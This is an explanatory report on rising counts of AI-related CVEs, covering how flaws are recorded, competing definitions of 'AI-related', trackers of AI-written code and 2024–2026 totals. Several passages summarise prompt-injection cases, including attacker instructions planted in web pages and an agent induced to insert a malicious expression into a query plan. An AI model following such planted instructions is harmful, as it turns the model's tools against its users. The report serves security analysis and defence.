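# Growth in AI-related CVEs and what the counts show about AI security risk

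## What is a CVE, and how does a flaw come to be counted?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. Each entry, or CVE record, describes one flaw in a product and has a unique number, such as CVE-2026-45386, so that a vendor, a researcher and a company's security staff know they are discussing the same flaw. The catalogue is international and voluntary. MITRE, a US non-profit, acts as its secretariat, and hundreds of other organisations write most of the entries. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the number of new records in 2026 passed 100,000 in November.

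The number of CVE records for products that build, run or rely on AI models has climbed steeply since 2024, and people often cite the totals as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. Whether the totals support that conclusion depends partly on how a flaw gets into the catalogue. That process is slower and involves more disagreement than simple counting.

Many of these products are AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Agents often get their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions where the model will read them, such as in a web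 page or a bug report, so that the model follows them.

### Discovery and report

The process of recording a flaw as a CVE starts when someone finds it. The finder may be an outside researcher, one of the vendor's own engineers, or, increasingly, someone using an AI system to examine the code. If an attacker finds the flaw first and keeps quiet, that discovery does not lead to a record.

Under the usual practice, coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows a fixed period, commonly 90 days, for a fix before the details become public. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and gives vendors 120 days to fix them. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Medians for outside reports about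 Google's Chrome browser were shorter, at 36 to 45 days in 2026. A record therefore tends to appear weeks or months after the discovery, so a jump in one month's records partly reflects earlier searching.

Reports can also get stuck in a maintainer's inbox. On GitHub, the site where many open-source AI projects keep their code, private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week for most of May, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). Maintainers do not get through all of this. In the programmes that Lbath and colleagues examined, outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26% of the reports that finders sent in bulk. (A missing fix does not bar a flaw from getting a CVE number, but a maintainer who never opens the report will not ask for one.)

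### Who decides that it is a vulnerability

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue CVE records. A CNA may be a software vendor, an open-source project, a research firm, a national response team or a bug bounty company. Each has a defined scope, often its own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability, roughly, as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rules forbid a CNA to decide whether to issue a record based solely on the type of technology, including AI.

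The CNA with the most fitting scope gets the first chance to assign a number. This is often the company or project that made the product, so the maker often has the first say on whether its product has a countable flaw. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines to assign a number or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, the Root must direct another CNA to assign a number within a further 72 hours. If the flaw is not yet public and the CNA denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to open a formal dispute.

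Many small vendors have no CNA. Their cases go to a CNA of last resort, and MITRE runs the largest part of that service (MITRE, 2026). It prefers requests from the vendor but accepts them from whoever found the flaw if the vendor refuses or cannot be reached. It also handles disputes with vendors that use a "bug bar", a threshold of risk below which they don't assign CVE numbers. MITRE's staff work mostly from requests, and they acknowledge that for some important past flaws, nobody outside MITRE requested a number.

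A CNA also decides how many numbers to assign to a report. Each flaw that a developer can fix independently of others gets its own number. Two coding errors that do harm only in combination therefore get one number. A flaw in shared code also gets one, however many products contain it, while similar mistakes in products that share no code should get one each. A CNA should assign one number if it cannot tell whether two problems can be fixed separately, but two if it cannot tell whether two products share the faulty code. If it remains unsure whether something is a vulnerability at all, it should lean towards assigning a number.

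These rules leave a lot of room for judgement, and the people applying them have limited time. *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, an analysis by Empirical Security, a firm that models vulnerability data, describes publication as "a deeply human process", with arguments over what deserves a CVE and which reports come first. The totals are not arbitrary, but a product can gain records because its maintainers became more diligent about requesting them, even if the quality of its code has not changed.

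### Publication

A CNA can reserve a number before it publishes anything, and reserved numbers have no public details. Once the CNA has disclosed the number, it should publish the full record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. Some miss the deadline, and MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* has a channel for reporting numbers that appear in public advisories but still have no published record.

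A published record must name at least one affected product, describe the flaw in prose and link to at least one public source. It must also give the type or cause of the flaw, preferably with a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of weakness types such as command injection or missing authentication. A severity score is optional.

A CNA may reject a CVE record after publication because it duplicates another or because no vulnerability existed. According to NIST's *Vulnerability Status*, the rejected number stays on the list so that people know it is invalid. A count that includes these entries will be too high. Counts by CVE number and by publication date can also differ, because the year in "CVE-2026" can be the year a CNA reserved the number, and the record may not be published until the following year.

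Many flaws also have an advisory in GitHub's own database, with an identifier beginning with GHSA. An advisory may or may not have a CVE number. GitHub is also a CNA, so maintainers of open-source projects can ask it for a CVE number. It received almost 4,000 such requests in May 2026, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier, and granted between 91 and 94% of them throughout the surge. GitHub reasonably takes the steady rate as a sign that the requests have not become worse, but the rate could also reflect how it checks requests under pressure.

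Before GitHub labels an advisory "reviewed", curators match the flaw to the right package, compare the affected versions with the release history and look for duplicates. Since mid-April 2026, this review has taken several weeks for a good part of the queue. Even before the surge, only about 8% of the 288,604 advisories published between 2019 and 2025 completed the review, according to Help Net Security's *In GitHub's advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others*. Some of the rest were waiting for review, and others concerned kinds of software that GitHub does not cover. Counts of GitHub advisories therefore differ from counts of CVE records, and adding the two together counts many flaws twice.

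### Scores and product data

Analysts usually rate a flaw's severity with a CVSS score, a number from 0 to 10 derived from attributes of the flaw such as the access an attacker needs. A score of 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical. The CNA may supply the score. For years the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 2005, also supplied its own. The NVD copies every published CVE record, and its analysts then "enrich" the record with a score, a CWE code and a machine-readable list of affected products.

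That arrangement broke down in February 2024, when NIST let the contract for its analysts lapse. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that a US government inspector general found a backlog of more than 27,000 records by the end of 2025. The inspector general also judged much of NIST's scoring redundant, because nearly 80% of submissions already had a score and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was scoring many of the same flaws.

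In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE record (NIST, 2026). The NVD still lists all published records, but its analysts now prioritize those with the greatest potential for widespread harm and leave the rest unscheduled. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA had already provided one, and it moved most of the old backlog to "Not Scheduled".

None of this removes a record from the total, but it weakens any count that depends on the added data, such as the number of critical flaws in AI products or the results of a search by product name. A newly reported flaw in a little-known agent platform may now have only a score from the organisation that issued the record, or no score at all. CISA has since set out a framework for better CVE data, described in September in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026).

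### Signs of attack

A few CVEs also appear on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEV. CISA adds a CVE to its KEV catalogue once it has reliable evidence that someone has used the flaw in a real attack, and the security firm VulnCheck keeps a broader list. Both lists depend on someone detecting the attack and sharing the evidence, so a flaw's absence from them is weak evidence of safety.

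When CISA lists a CVE, it tends to do so quickly. Among the CVEs listed within 90 days of their record, Lbath and colleagues found a median gap of 2 to 5 days between record and listing in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24 and 30% of each year's entries joined the list on or before the day of their record, meaning attackers exploited those flaws before the record appeared.

Defenders who cannot wait for evidence of exploitation use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Pages such as Bitsight's *CVE-2026-45386 Details* display this probability beside the CVE record.

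### One small record

Even a minor flaw can be counted as a CVE. CVE-2026-45386, for example, affects Open WebUI, a program that people install on their own servers to chat with language models, alone or in shared channels. Pinning a message in a channel changes the stored message, so it should require write permission. Before version 0.9.5, the software checked only for read permission, so a user with read-only access could pin or unpin anyone's message.

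GitHub, acting as the CNA, reserved the number on 12 May 2026. It published its advisory on 14 May, according to the copy in GCVE's *GHSA-5GC6-XHV4-2WG6* (2026), and the CVE Program published the official record, *Open WebUI* (2026), the next day. The record classifies the flaw as CWE-639, an authorisation bypass, and gives it a medium CVSS score of 4.3. It lists how the flaw was discovered as "unknown", so it does not show whether an AI system helped to find it. On 19 May CISA added that a proof of concept existed, that an attacker could not readily automate the attack and that the technical impact was partial. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-45386* (2026) showed an EPSS score below 1% and no KEV listing.

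The same list of notable flaws in Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) also includes CVE-2026-25253, in the popular agent platform OpenClaw. OpenClaw's interface accepted a server address from a web link, connected to it without asking the user, and sent it the user's authentication token. An attacker who controlled the address could collect the token and act as the user, with access to whatever tools the agent had. In some configurations, the attacker could then take over the machine.

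A tally of AI-related CVEs counts each flaw once, regardless of severity. The OpenClaw flaw and the pinning flaw each add one, as would a flaw that gave anyone on the internet full control of the server.

Weighting each record by its CVSS score would separate the two flaws, but only by severity, which is how bad a flaw could be if somebody used it. Risk also depends on how likely that use is, how many systems are exposed and what those systems hold. The OpenClaw flaw is equally severe on a hobbyist's spare laptop and on a machine with the passwords to a company's servers, but it poses more risk on the second. The pinning flaw can pose more risk than its score implies. Kaspersky points out that pinned messages in company installations often contain instructions or announcements, so a prankster or a disgruntled employee could easily mislead colleagues. For this reason Abdullahi advises security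 teams to prioritize repairs by evidence of exploitation, the exposure of their own systems and the likely damage to the business, along with the score. Security teams can look up this information for their own machines, but a national total of CVE records doesn't include it.

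## What counts as an AI-related vulnerability?

A CVE record has no field for whether AI was involved, so anyone counting AI-related flaws has to sort through the records and decide which ones qualify. People disagree about the criteria.

The pinning flaw in Open WebUI is a vulnerability in AI software, meaning a product that builds, runs or relies on AI models. CVE-2026-3503 is in wolfSSL, an encryption library unrelated to AI, but it counts as AI-related because researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology traced the faulty code to Devin, an AI coding agent. CVE-2026-34197 is in Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs. According to VulnCheck, security researcher Naveen Sunkavally found the flaw with the help of an AI tool.

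A flaw can be AI-related because of the product it is in, the tool that wrote the code or the way someone found it. Some flaws qualify on more than one ground. A flaw in the agent platform OpenClaw, for example, can qualify on the first two, because OpenClaw is AI software and AI tools wrote much of it. A total for one category can mislead when quoted as evidence about another. For instance, a rise in the number of flaws found with AI's help may mean only that people are searching harder, and much of what they search is not AI software.

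### Flaws in code that AI wrote

The main public count of AI-written flaws is Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a tracker that covers advisories from May 2025 onwards. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI tool and accepting the code it produces with little or no reading.)

The tracker relies on Git, which most programmers use to store their code. Git records every change, or commit, with its author's name and a message. The team starts from a published advisory and looks for the commit that fixed the flaw. It then uses Git's "blame" command to find the earlier commit that last changed the faulty lines, and checks that commit for an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author line, a bot's email address or a telltale phrase in the message. The method page of Vibe Security Radar lists 40 tools the team checks for. Finally, because a commit can change the same file as a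 flaw without introducing it, the team uses a language model to identify the flaw from the fix and assess whether the earlier commit caused it.

The team had confirmed 74 cases by 20 March 2026. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* assigns 18 of them to 2025 and 56 to the first three months of 2026, including 35 in March. On 24 March the dashboard showed 78 cases, 43 of them high or critical. Months later, the Italian magazine Panorama's *Vibe Coding* found the count still at 78.

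These numbers are small, and the method is certain to undercount. Of the 46,831 advisories the team scanned, only about 11,200 (24%) had a fix whose history it could trace. The method misses closed-source products entirely. Some tools, including the inline suggestions in GitHub Copilot, leave no signature, and developers can delete the signatures that others leave. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appears most often in the results, but Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, attributes this mostly to the fact that it always leaves a signature. A ranking of coding tools by these counts would therefore largely reflect how consistently each tool leaves one.

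In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Zhao estimates that the true number of cases across open-source software is five to ten times what his team detects, or roughly 400 to 700. His example is OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories. The team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them because the developers had removed most signs of AI use. Zhao's estimate is an informed guess. If AI wrote the faulty code behind every OpenClaw advisory, the true number for that project would be about 15 times the confirmed number, but few projects rely on AI so heavily, and nobody has measured the ratio for the rest.

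Zhao warned in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* against dividing 74 by the 43,849 advisories the team had scanned at that point and concluding that AI is behind fewer than 0.2% of new flaws. The 74 are a lower bound, Zhao said, because AI may also have written code behind the remaining advisories without the team being able to detect it.

The count doesn't show that AI writes worse code than people do. That would require comparing the number of vulnerabilities with the amount of code each writes. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code alone had recently accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub. But that figure covers one month, while the advisories concern code that people and tools wrote over many years, so the two aren't comparable.

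*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) instead uses a detector built to tell AI-generated code from human-written code. The researchers applied it to commits from the top 1,000 GitHub repositories between 2022 and 2025 and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. The detector can catch AI-generated code even when someone has removed the signature, but it sometimes guesses wrong. The study found that AI-generated code was concentrated in tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and the security-critical configuration. If AI mostly writes the parts where a mistake does little harm, a low rate of flaws per line would make its code look safer than it is in a simple comparison with human-written code.

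### Flaws that AI found

Finders are hard to identify even when they are human. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tried to identify who had found each of the 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026. The official record listed a finder for fewer than half. By adding vendors' acknowledgements, bug bounty programmes and the credits in open-source code changes, Mosk identified at least one finder for 73%.

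The resulting database has 41,299 finders, of whom 14 are AI systems and 10 are automated tools. These figures may understate AI's role, because credit normally goes to a person or a team, and a researcher who used a model to find a flaw may never mention it. VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in its report on the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Any such count can include only flaws for which someone disclosed the use of AI.

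### How people list flaws in AI software

In headline totals, "AI-related CVEs" usually means flaws in AI software. One way to list them is by vendor. The security firm Expel, for example, tracks more than 1,250 CVEs across 50 AI vendors. This method is quick, but whoever compiles the list must decide whether a company like Microsoft is an AI vendor and, if so, which of its products count.

The usual alternative is to search the CVE records for keywords. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues ran a keyword filter over a database of 330,239 CVEs for *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company TrendAI. They then had a language model check the matches, with a confidence score for each. This identified 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025, in eight categories.

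The largest category, with 3,127 records or 51.4% of the total, is graphics processors (GPUs) and other AI hardware, including the drivers and supporting software for Nvidia's chips. GPUs do most of the computing for modern AI, so there is a case for including them. But people also use them to play games, and the list includes display driver flaws whether or not the affected computers are used for AI. Without this category, 2,959 records remain. Machine-learning frameworks such as TensorFlow account for 1,624 and tools built on large language models (LLMs) for 1,243. "Agentic AI", the category most people have in mind when they worry about these totals, accounts for 363, or 6.0% of all records.

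The categories overlap. A flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, could belong under both LLM tools and agentic AI. The eight category counts add up to 8,204, about a third more than the number of distinct records.

A model check does not remove every mistake. Girnus and colleagues report 102 CVEs for MCP servers, 95 of them in 2025 and none in 2024. The other seven would have to date from 2023 or earlier, but Anthropic didn't release the protocol until November 2024. Either the filter caught some unrelated use of the letters "MCP" or one of the figures is wrong. Seven records hardly matter in a total of 6,086, but a classifier produced that total, so it may contain other errors.

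A narrower reading of "AI-related" gives a much smaller share. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used two AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025, one proposing a label and the other criticising it. They labelled 1.57% of the CVEs, or about 2,000, as relevant to AI. TrendAI's yearly figures for 2021 to 2024 work out at 2.8% of all CVEs, nearly twice that share for roughly the same period.

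Maugeri also split the 1.57% by type of flaw. Traditional flaws in the software that AI systems depend on made up 1.05 percentage points, or two-thirds of the AI-relevant records. Security staff have been fixing this kind of defect for decades. The other 0.52 points were "adversarial" flaws, which concern attacks on the model's behaviour, such as corrupting its training data or manipulating it with crafted input. Maugeri found some types of adversarial attack underrepresented in the CVE list and called for more detailed reporting of them, so the 0.52 points may partly reflect which flaws people report.

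Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence of how often a keyword search goes wrong, because they checked their matches by hand. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, they searched GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for general terms such as "llm" and "embeddings", model names such as "claude" and "llama", and tools and protocols such as "langchain" and "mcp". The search returned 295 advisories for 133 software packages.

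One researcher then classified each package from its documentation, and a second reviewed the result. They asked whether the package would still have a purpose without its LLM functions. They classified 84 packages, with 226 advisories, as LLM software. Another 16 packages, with 34 advisories, were possible cases because they work without an LLM but are often used alongside one, like the workflow tool n8n or the database Milvus. The remaining 33, with 35 advisories, had no real connection to LLMs. They included Wasmtime, which runs programs in a format designed for web browsers.

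About 12% of the matches were false, or 23% if the possible cases also count as false. A total that treats n8n as an agent platform already reflects a decision about such cases. The check didn't measure how many relevant advisories the search missed. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword search misses those that don't use the expected words, and nobody has read all the rejected advisories to count them.

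### The weaknesses in AI software

Most of the flaws are familiar types. Shifat and colleagues found 99 different CWE codes in their 295 advisories and no new class of weakness specific to LLM systems. Six of the weakness types in their top ten are also in the top ten that Girnus and colleagues compiled from their own collection.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Count in Shifat and colleagues (295 advisories) | Count in Girnus and colleagues (664 CVEs) |
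| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | The program runs an attacker's text as code | 24 | 45 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | Loading a data or model file runs code hidden inside it | 22 | 38 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | An attacker's text becomes part of a command | 22 | 24 |
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | The same, in a command to the operating system | 19 | 35 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | A web page runs an attacker's script in another user's browser | 19 | 62 |
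| Path traversal (CWE-22) | A crafted file name leads the program outside its permitted folder | 18 | 20 |

The agreement is reassuring, but the TrendAI column covers only 664 records, because the other 5,422 had no CWE data. Those 664 are not a representative sample. Over half of the full collection concerns GPUs and hardware, where memory-handling errors are typical, yet the only such error in TrendAI's top ten is integer overflow, in last place. The ranking so far describes AI applications better than it describes the collection as a whole.

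The codes are also not fully reliable. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, built an AI tool that compares a record's CWE code with the advisory, the fix and the faulty code, and ran it on 15,556 open-source CVEs. The NVD's code exactly matched the tool's answer in 49.7% of cases. In another 31.4%, the NVD's code was defensible because some CWE categories overlap or contain narrower ones. In 3.6%, it appeared to contradict the evidence. The tool also makes mistakes (it chose the right code for 85 of 100 test cases), so the researchers reviewed the 564 apparent contradictions by hand and confirmed 434.

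A common error was to label a flaw by its consequence instead of its cause, for instance "exposure of sensitive information" for an encryption mistake that exposed a key. Nong and colleagues also found that labels tended to be more precise for injection flaws than for memory errors, which makes the injection counts in the table above more reliable. But one recurring mistake was to confuse one kind of injection with another. We can safely conclude that injection dominates AI applications, but code injection's lead over command injection, 24 to 22, is too small to rely on.

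CWE labels can hide a new kind of weakness, which limits the finding that AI software has no new class of weakness. People who label records choose from an existing list, so they tend to put an unfamiliar problem in the nearest old category. A CWE code also describes how the software fails but not how an attacker reaches the failure. In one advisory that Shifat and colleagues examined, an attacker's prompt influences what the model passes to a tool, the software does not check the model's output, and a program then executes it. The CWE code for a flaw like this records an injection but not the model's part in it.

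To recover that part, two of the researchers read a random 100 of the 260 advisories for LLM and possible LLM packages. They labelled each advisory with one or more risks from the 2025 list of ten LLM risks by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Their agreement was good before they discussed their differences (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

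Supply chain risk, meaning compromised or vulnerable models, data, tools and dependencies, applied to 44 advisories. Excessive agency, where a model has more freedom or permissions than is safe, applied to 20, and prompt injection to 18. Disclosure of sensitive information and uncontrolled resource consumption each applied to 17, unsafe handling of model output to 12, data or model poisoning to 7, and weaknesses in embeddings (the numerical form in which many AI systems store text for searching) to 1. No advisory concerned misinformation or the leaking of a system's hidden instructions, though Shifat and colleagues suspect that people don't report these as advisories.

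The combinations of labels are more informative than the ranking. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label, and ten of the 18 that involved prompt injection also involved excessive agency. In those ten, the attacker can get instructions to the model, and the model can act on them. Command injection was the most frequent CWE code among the excessive agency cases, which fits the pattern of a familiar flaw that attackers can now reach through a model.

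The "supply chain" category covers 44% of this sample and two-thirds of Maugeri's AI-relevant records, but only 1.9% of TrendAI's collection, where it means little more than package managers and stores of downloadable models. The three figures measure different things, so anyone who quotes one needs to say whose definition it follows.

### Whether the attack needs the model

A stricter test counts only flaws that an attacker can't exploit without the model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) calls a flaw "LLM-in-the-loop" if something the model does triggers it. The model might write the harmful code or database query, choose a tool and its inputs, or produce output that another part of the program handles unsafely. The paper calls other flaws in software that uses an LLM "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerabilities.

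AI software can have vulnerabilities that depend on a model's output as well as ordinary software flaws. The first kind occurred in Langroid, a framework for building agents, where an attacker could induce the agent to put a malicious expression into a query plan, which the program then evaluated (CVE-2025-46725). In Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running models, a crafted model file could execute code as soon as someone loaded it, without the model producing any output (CVE-2024-11394). This is unsafe deserialization, which was a known problem long before LLMs and can also occur with files that don't contain models.

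To see how common the first kind is, Ma and colleagues searched three databases for flaws in the 230 open-source products on the target list of Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI and machine learning. After removing duplicates, they had 2,888. Five security researchers labelled each flaw independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 2,772 to be unrelated to LLMs. Of the remaining 116, 75 were ecosystem flaws and 41 were in the loop. An earlier collection of 1,229 supposedly LLM-related vulnerabilities contained only 11 in which the attack needed an LLM.

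In 20 of the 41 cases, the program ran code or expressions that the model had generated. Seven cases involved generated database queries, and another seven involved the actions of an agent or tool. The CWE codes are again the old ones, but more concentrated, with four kinds of injection accounting for 65.9%.

These counts are conservative because the researchers excluded cases with too little evidence. The collection also covers many kinds of machine-learning products and ends in 2025, so the figure of 1.4% (41 of 2,888) would be a poor guide to today's agent platforms. After discarding irrelevant packages, Shifat and colleagues found prompt injection in 18 of 100 advisories. By either count, most flaws in AI software do not depend on the model's behavior.

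### One year under several definitions

For 2024, published totals of AI-related CVEs run from 4 to 1,583.

| Whose count | What it covers | CVEs in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jordan | In practice, prompt injection in AI tools | 4 |
| Girnus and colleagues | Agentic AI only | 74 |
| Girnus and colleagues | LLM tools and applications only | 419 |
| Wallarm | AI flaws, with a broad view of connected interfaces | 439 |
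| Girnus and colleagues | All eight categories, including GPU drivers | 1,583 |

The lowest figure is from *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (Jordan, 2025), an article for the security company Fluency. It lists four flaws, in LangChain, Vanna.AI, PandasAI and the code editor Cursor, all involving prompt injection. Jordan objects that Wallarm treats almost any flaw near an API (an interface through which programs call one another) as an AI vulnerability, whether or not a model or an AI framework was involved. Wallarm sells API protection, and Jordan argues that its total reflects its marketing.

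This has some merit, but Jordan's own count has problems. It is supposed to cover flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, yet it omits the Transformers flaw described above, which fits that description and dates from 2024. The 2025 list, which had 13 entries when the article appeared, does include such flaws, among them unsafe deserialization in BentoML, a tool for deploying models. Jordan interprets the change between the two years as a sign that vulnerabilities are moving from the prompt to the surrounding infrastructure, but a change in which flaws were listed would produce the same pattern. The 2025 list also includes a crash in ASUS's AI Suite 3, a utility for adjusting fans and clock speeds on the company's motherboards, which seems to have been included because it has "AI" in its name.

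Both extremes can still be useful, for different purposes. A company deciding what to patch needs the broad list, including GPU drivers, because an attacker can take over an AI server through its driver. (It would do better to start from an inventory of its own software, whether or not that software is labeled "AI".) Someone asking whether LLM applications and agents are accumulating flaws needs a count without driver flaws, which are numerous enough to hide a change in everything else. The categories for LLM tools and agentic AI are better suited to that question, provided that whoever compiles the counts applies the same rule every year.

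The in-the-loop count is the right one for judging whether language models open up a new way to attack software, but producing it requires people to read each record and reconstruct the attack. A total for AI software doesn't measure the safety of AI-written code. It would include OpenClaw's flaws even if people had written every line of OpenClaw, and it would exclude the wolfSSL flaw because wolfSSL is not AI software.

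## How much have the counts risen?

All the main counts of vulnerabilities in AI software have risen, but the published increases range from 35% to 1,025% a year. Girnus and colleagues at TrendAI compiled the longest series that uses the same definition throughout, a broad one that includes GPU drivers.

| Year | All CVEs | AI-related CVEs | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 18,672 | 178 | 0.95% |
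| 2019 | 19,200 | 201 | 1.05% |
| 2020 | 19,776 | 194 | 0.98% |
| 2021 | 22,304 | 539 | 2.42% |
| 2022 | 26,491 | 569 | 2.15% |
| 2023 | 29,357 | 692 | 2.36% |
| 2024 | 40,844 | 1,583 | 3.87% |
| 2025 | 48,164 | 2,130 | 4.42% |

The AI count grew twelvefold over these seven years, while the count of all CVEs grew 2.6-fold. Most of the gain in AI's share came in 2021 and 2024. In 2021, an audit of Google's TensorFlow framework produced a burst of records, and the share then stayed between 2.1 and 2.5% for three years. In 2024, the AI count more than doubled.

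Figures from Girnus and colleagues show that the overall growth in AI-related CVEs slowed in 2025, although they describe it as a year of "sustained acceleration". The count rose by 891 records (129%) in 2024 and by 547 (34.6%) in 2025. It still grew faster than CVEs as a whole, which rose by 17.9% in 2025, but the gap was smaller than in 2024.

The increase in 2025 was also uneven. GPU and hardware flaws rose by 21.6%, only slightly faster than all CVEs. Flaws in machine-learning frameworks rose by 52.2%, those in LLM tools by 80.4%, from 419 to 756, and those in agentic AI by 255%, from 74 to 263. Flaws in data pipelines fell by 11.4%. The broad total understates the growth in flaws in LLM tools and agents because the hardware category is large and grew slowly.

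### Counts for 2026

TrendAI's series stops before the steepest part of the rise, but *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), continues to August 2026. GTIG tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software from January 2025 onwards, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* reported that 782 of the 2026 vulnerabilities were in frameworks for building and coordinating agents, such as Flowise and Langflow, and another 212 were in software for running models on servers.

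GTIG's definition is narrower than TrendAI's. Subtracting 1,500 from 2,076 leaves at most 576 flaws for all of 2025, about a quarter of TrendAI's 2,130. TrendAI's figures imply roughly 900 GPU and hardware flaws that year, so GTIG must have left most of those out.

Kaspersky (2026) found a much steeper rise. It recorded 935 vulnerabilities in AI and LLM services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025, which implies a starting figure of about 94. One product, OpenClaw, had over 200 CVEs in the quarter, according to Kaspersky's full quarterly report. Without them, the total would be around 730, still nearly eight times the starting figure.

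Kaspersky draws on GitHub advisories and the Russian vulnerability database BDU as well as the CVE list, so some of the 935 flaws may have no CVE number. It also warns that its figures for past periods can change from one report to the next. Adding or removing a few dozen flaws would hardly affect the total of 935, but it could noticeably change a multiple calculated from 94.

The Russian security company Solar found a slower increase. It counted 46 flaws in AI services and tools such as Langflow, n8n and the data collector Crawl4AI in the third quarter of 2026, up 207% from 15 a year earlier, according to CNews' *ГК «Солар»: в ИИ-сервисах на 200% выросло количество уязвимостей* (2026). Solar's count of vulnerabilities in all products rose faster over the same period, by 295% to 874, according to CNews' *ГК «Солар»: на фоне развития ИИ число выявленных уязвимостей в III квартале* (2026).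 On these figures, AI's share fell from about 6.8% to 5.3%, although Solar itself gives a share of 7% for the quarter, which does not match 46 out of 874. This is weak evidence that the share declined, because Solar tracks only a small selection of published flaws and 13 more AI flaws would have kept the share level.

### The rise in all CVEs

CVEs overall also rose sharply in 2026. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, an increase of 126%. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

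Most of the increase came after the winter. NIST received a third more CVE submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Kaspersky's count of all vulnerabilities was 59% higher for the first half of the year, according to CNews' *Число атак с вредоносным ПО, эксплуатирующим уязвимости, в России выросло на 24%* (2026). For the third quarter, it was 2.9 times the year-earlier level, according to CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026). The National Vulnerability Database published around 130 CVEs a day throughout 2025, but about 590 a day during a 24-day stretch in autumn 2026, according to @IT's *「非公開APIだから安全」はもう通用しない AIが変える脆弱性発見の常識*.

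The research group Epoch AI found a similar jump in serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations that issue CVE records. These organisations published about 1,550 high and critical CVEs in June and 2,500 in July, according to @IT's *Claude Mythos発表後、CVEが異常増加 7月は発表前の5倍に* (2026). The July figure was about five times the highest monthly number before April 2026.

Changes in the total also affect AI's share. The Linux kernel project became a CNA in February 2024 and began assigning large numbers of CVEs, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025. AI's share in those years would have been somewhat higher if Linux had kept its earlier practice, even with the same AI flaws.

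Researchers disagree even on the total for a single month. GTIG counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026, 17% more than the 4,302 counted by Lbath and colleagues, who used the public CVE list as it stood on 31 October. The difference may be because GTIG assigned flaws to months by a different date or included records that CNAs later rejected.

A difference in dates seems more likely, because the gap does not appear to persist. GTIG found that attackers had exploited one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. If those are the 141 exploited vulnerabilities it recorded from January to August, it counted about 60,800 disclosures in that period. Lbath and colleagues have about 72,800 records for January to September, so the two totals are consistent if September had about 12,000. That is plausible, since GTIG counted 10,740 for August and Lbath and colleagues counted 16,949 for October.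 If GTIG's figure had been 17% too high in every month, September would have had to have about 21,000 records, well above October's count.

Estimates of growth within 2026 depend on the source of the January figure. Disclosures doubled between January and August if both figures come from GTIG, but they rose two and a half times if the January figure comes from Lbath and colleagues. Comparisons between longer periods are less sensitive to this choice.

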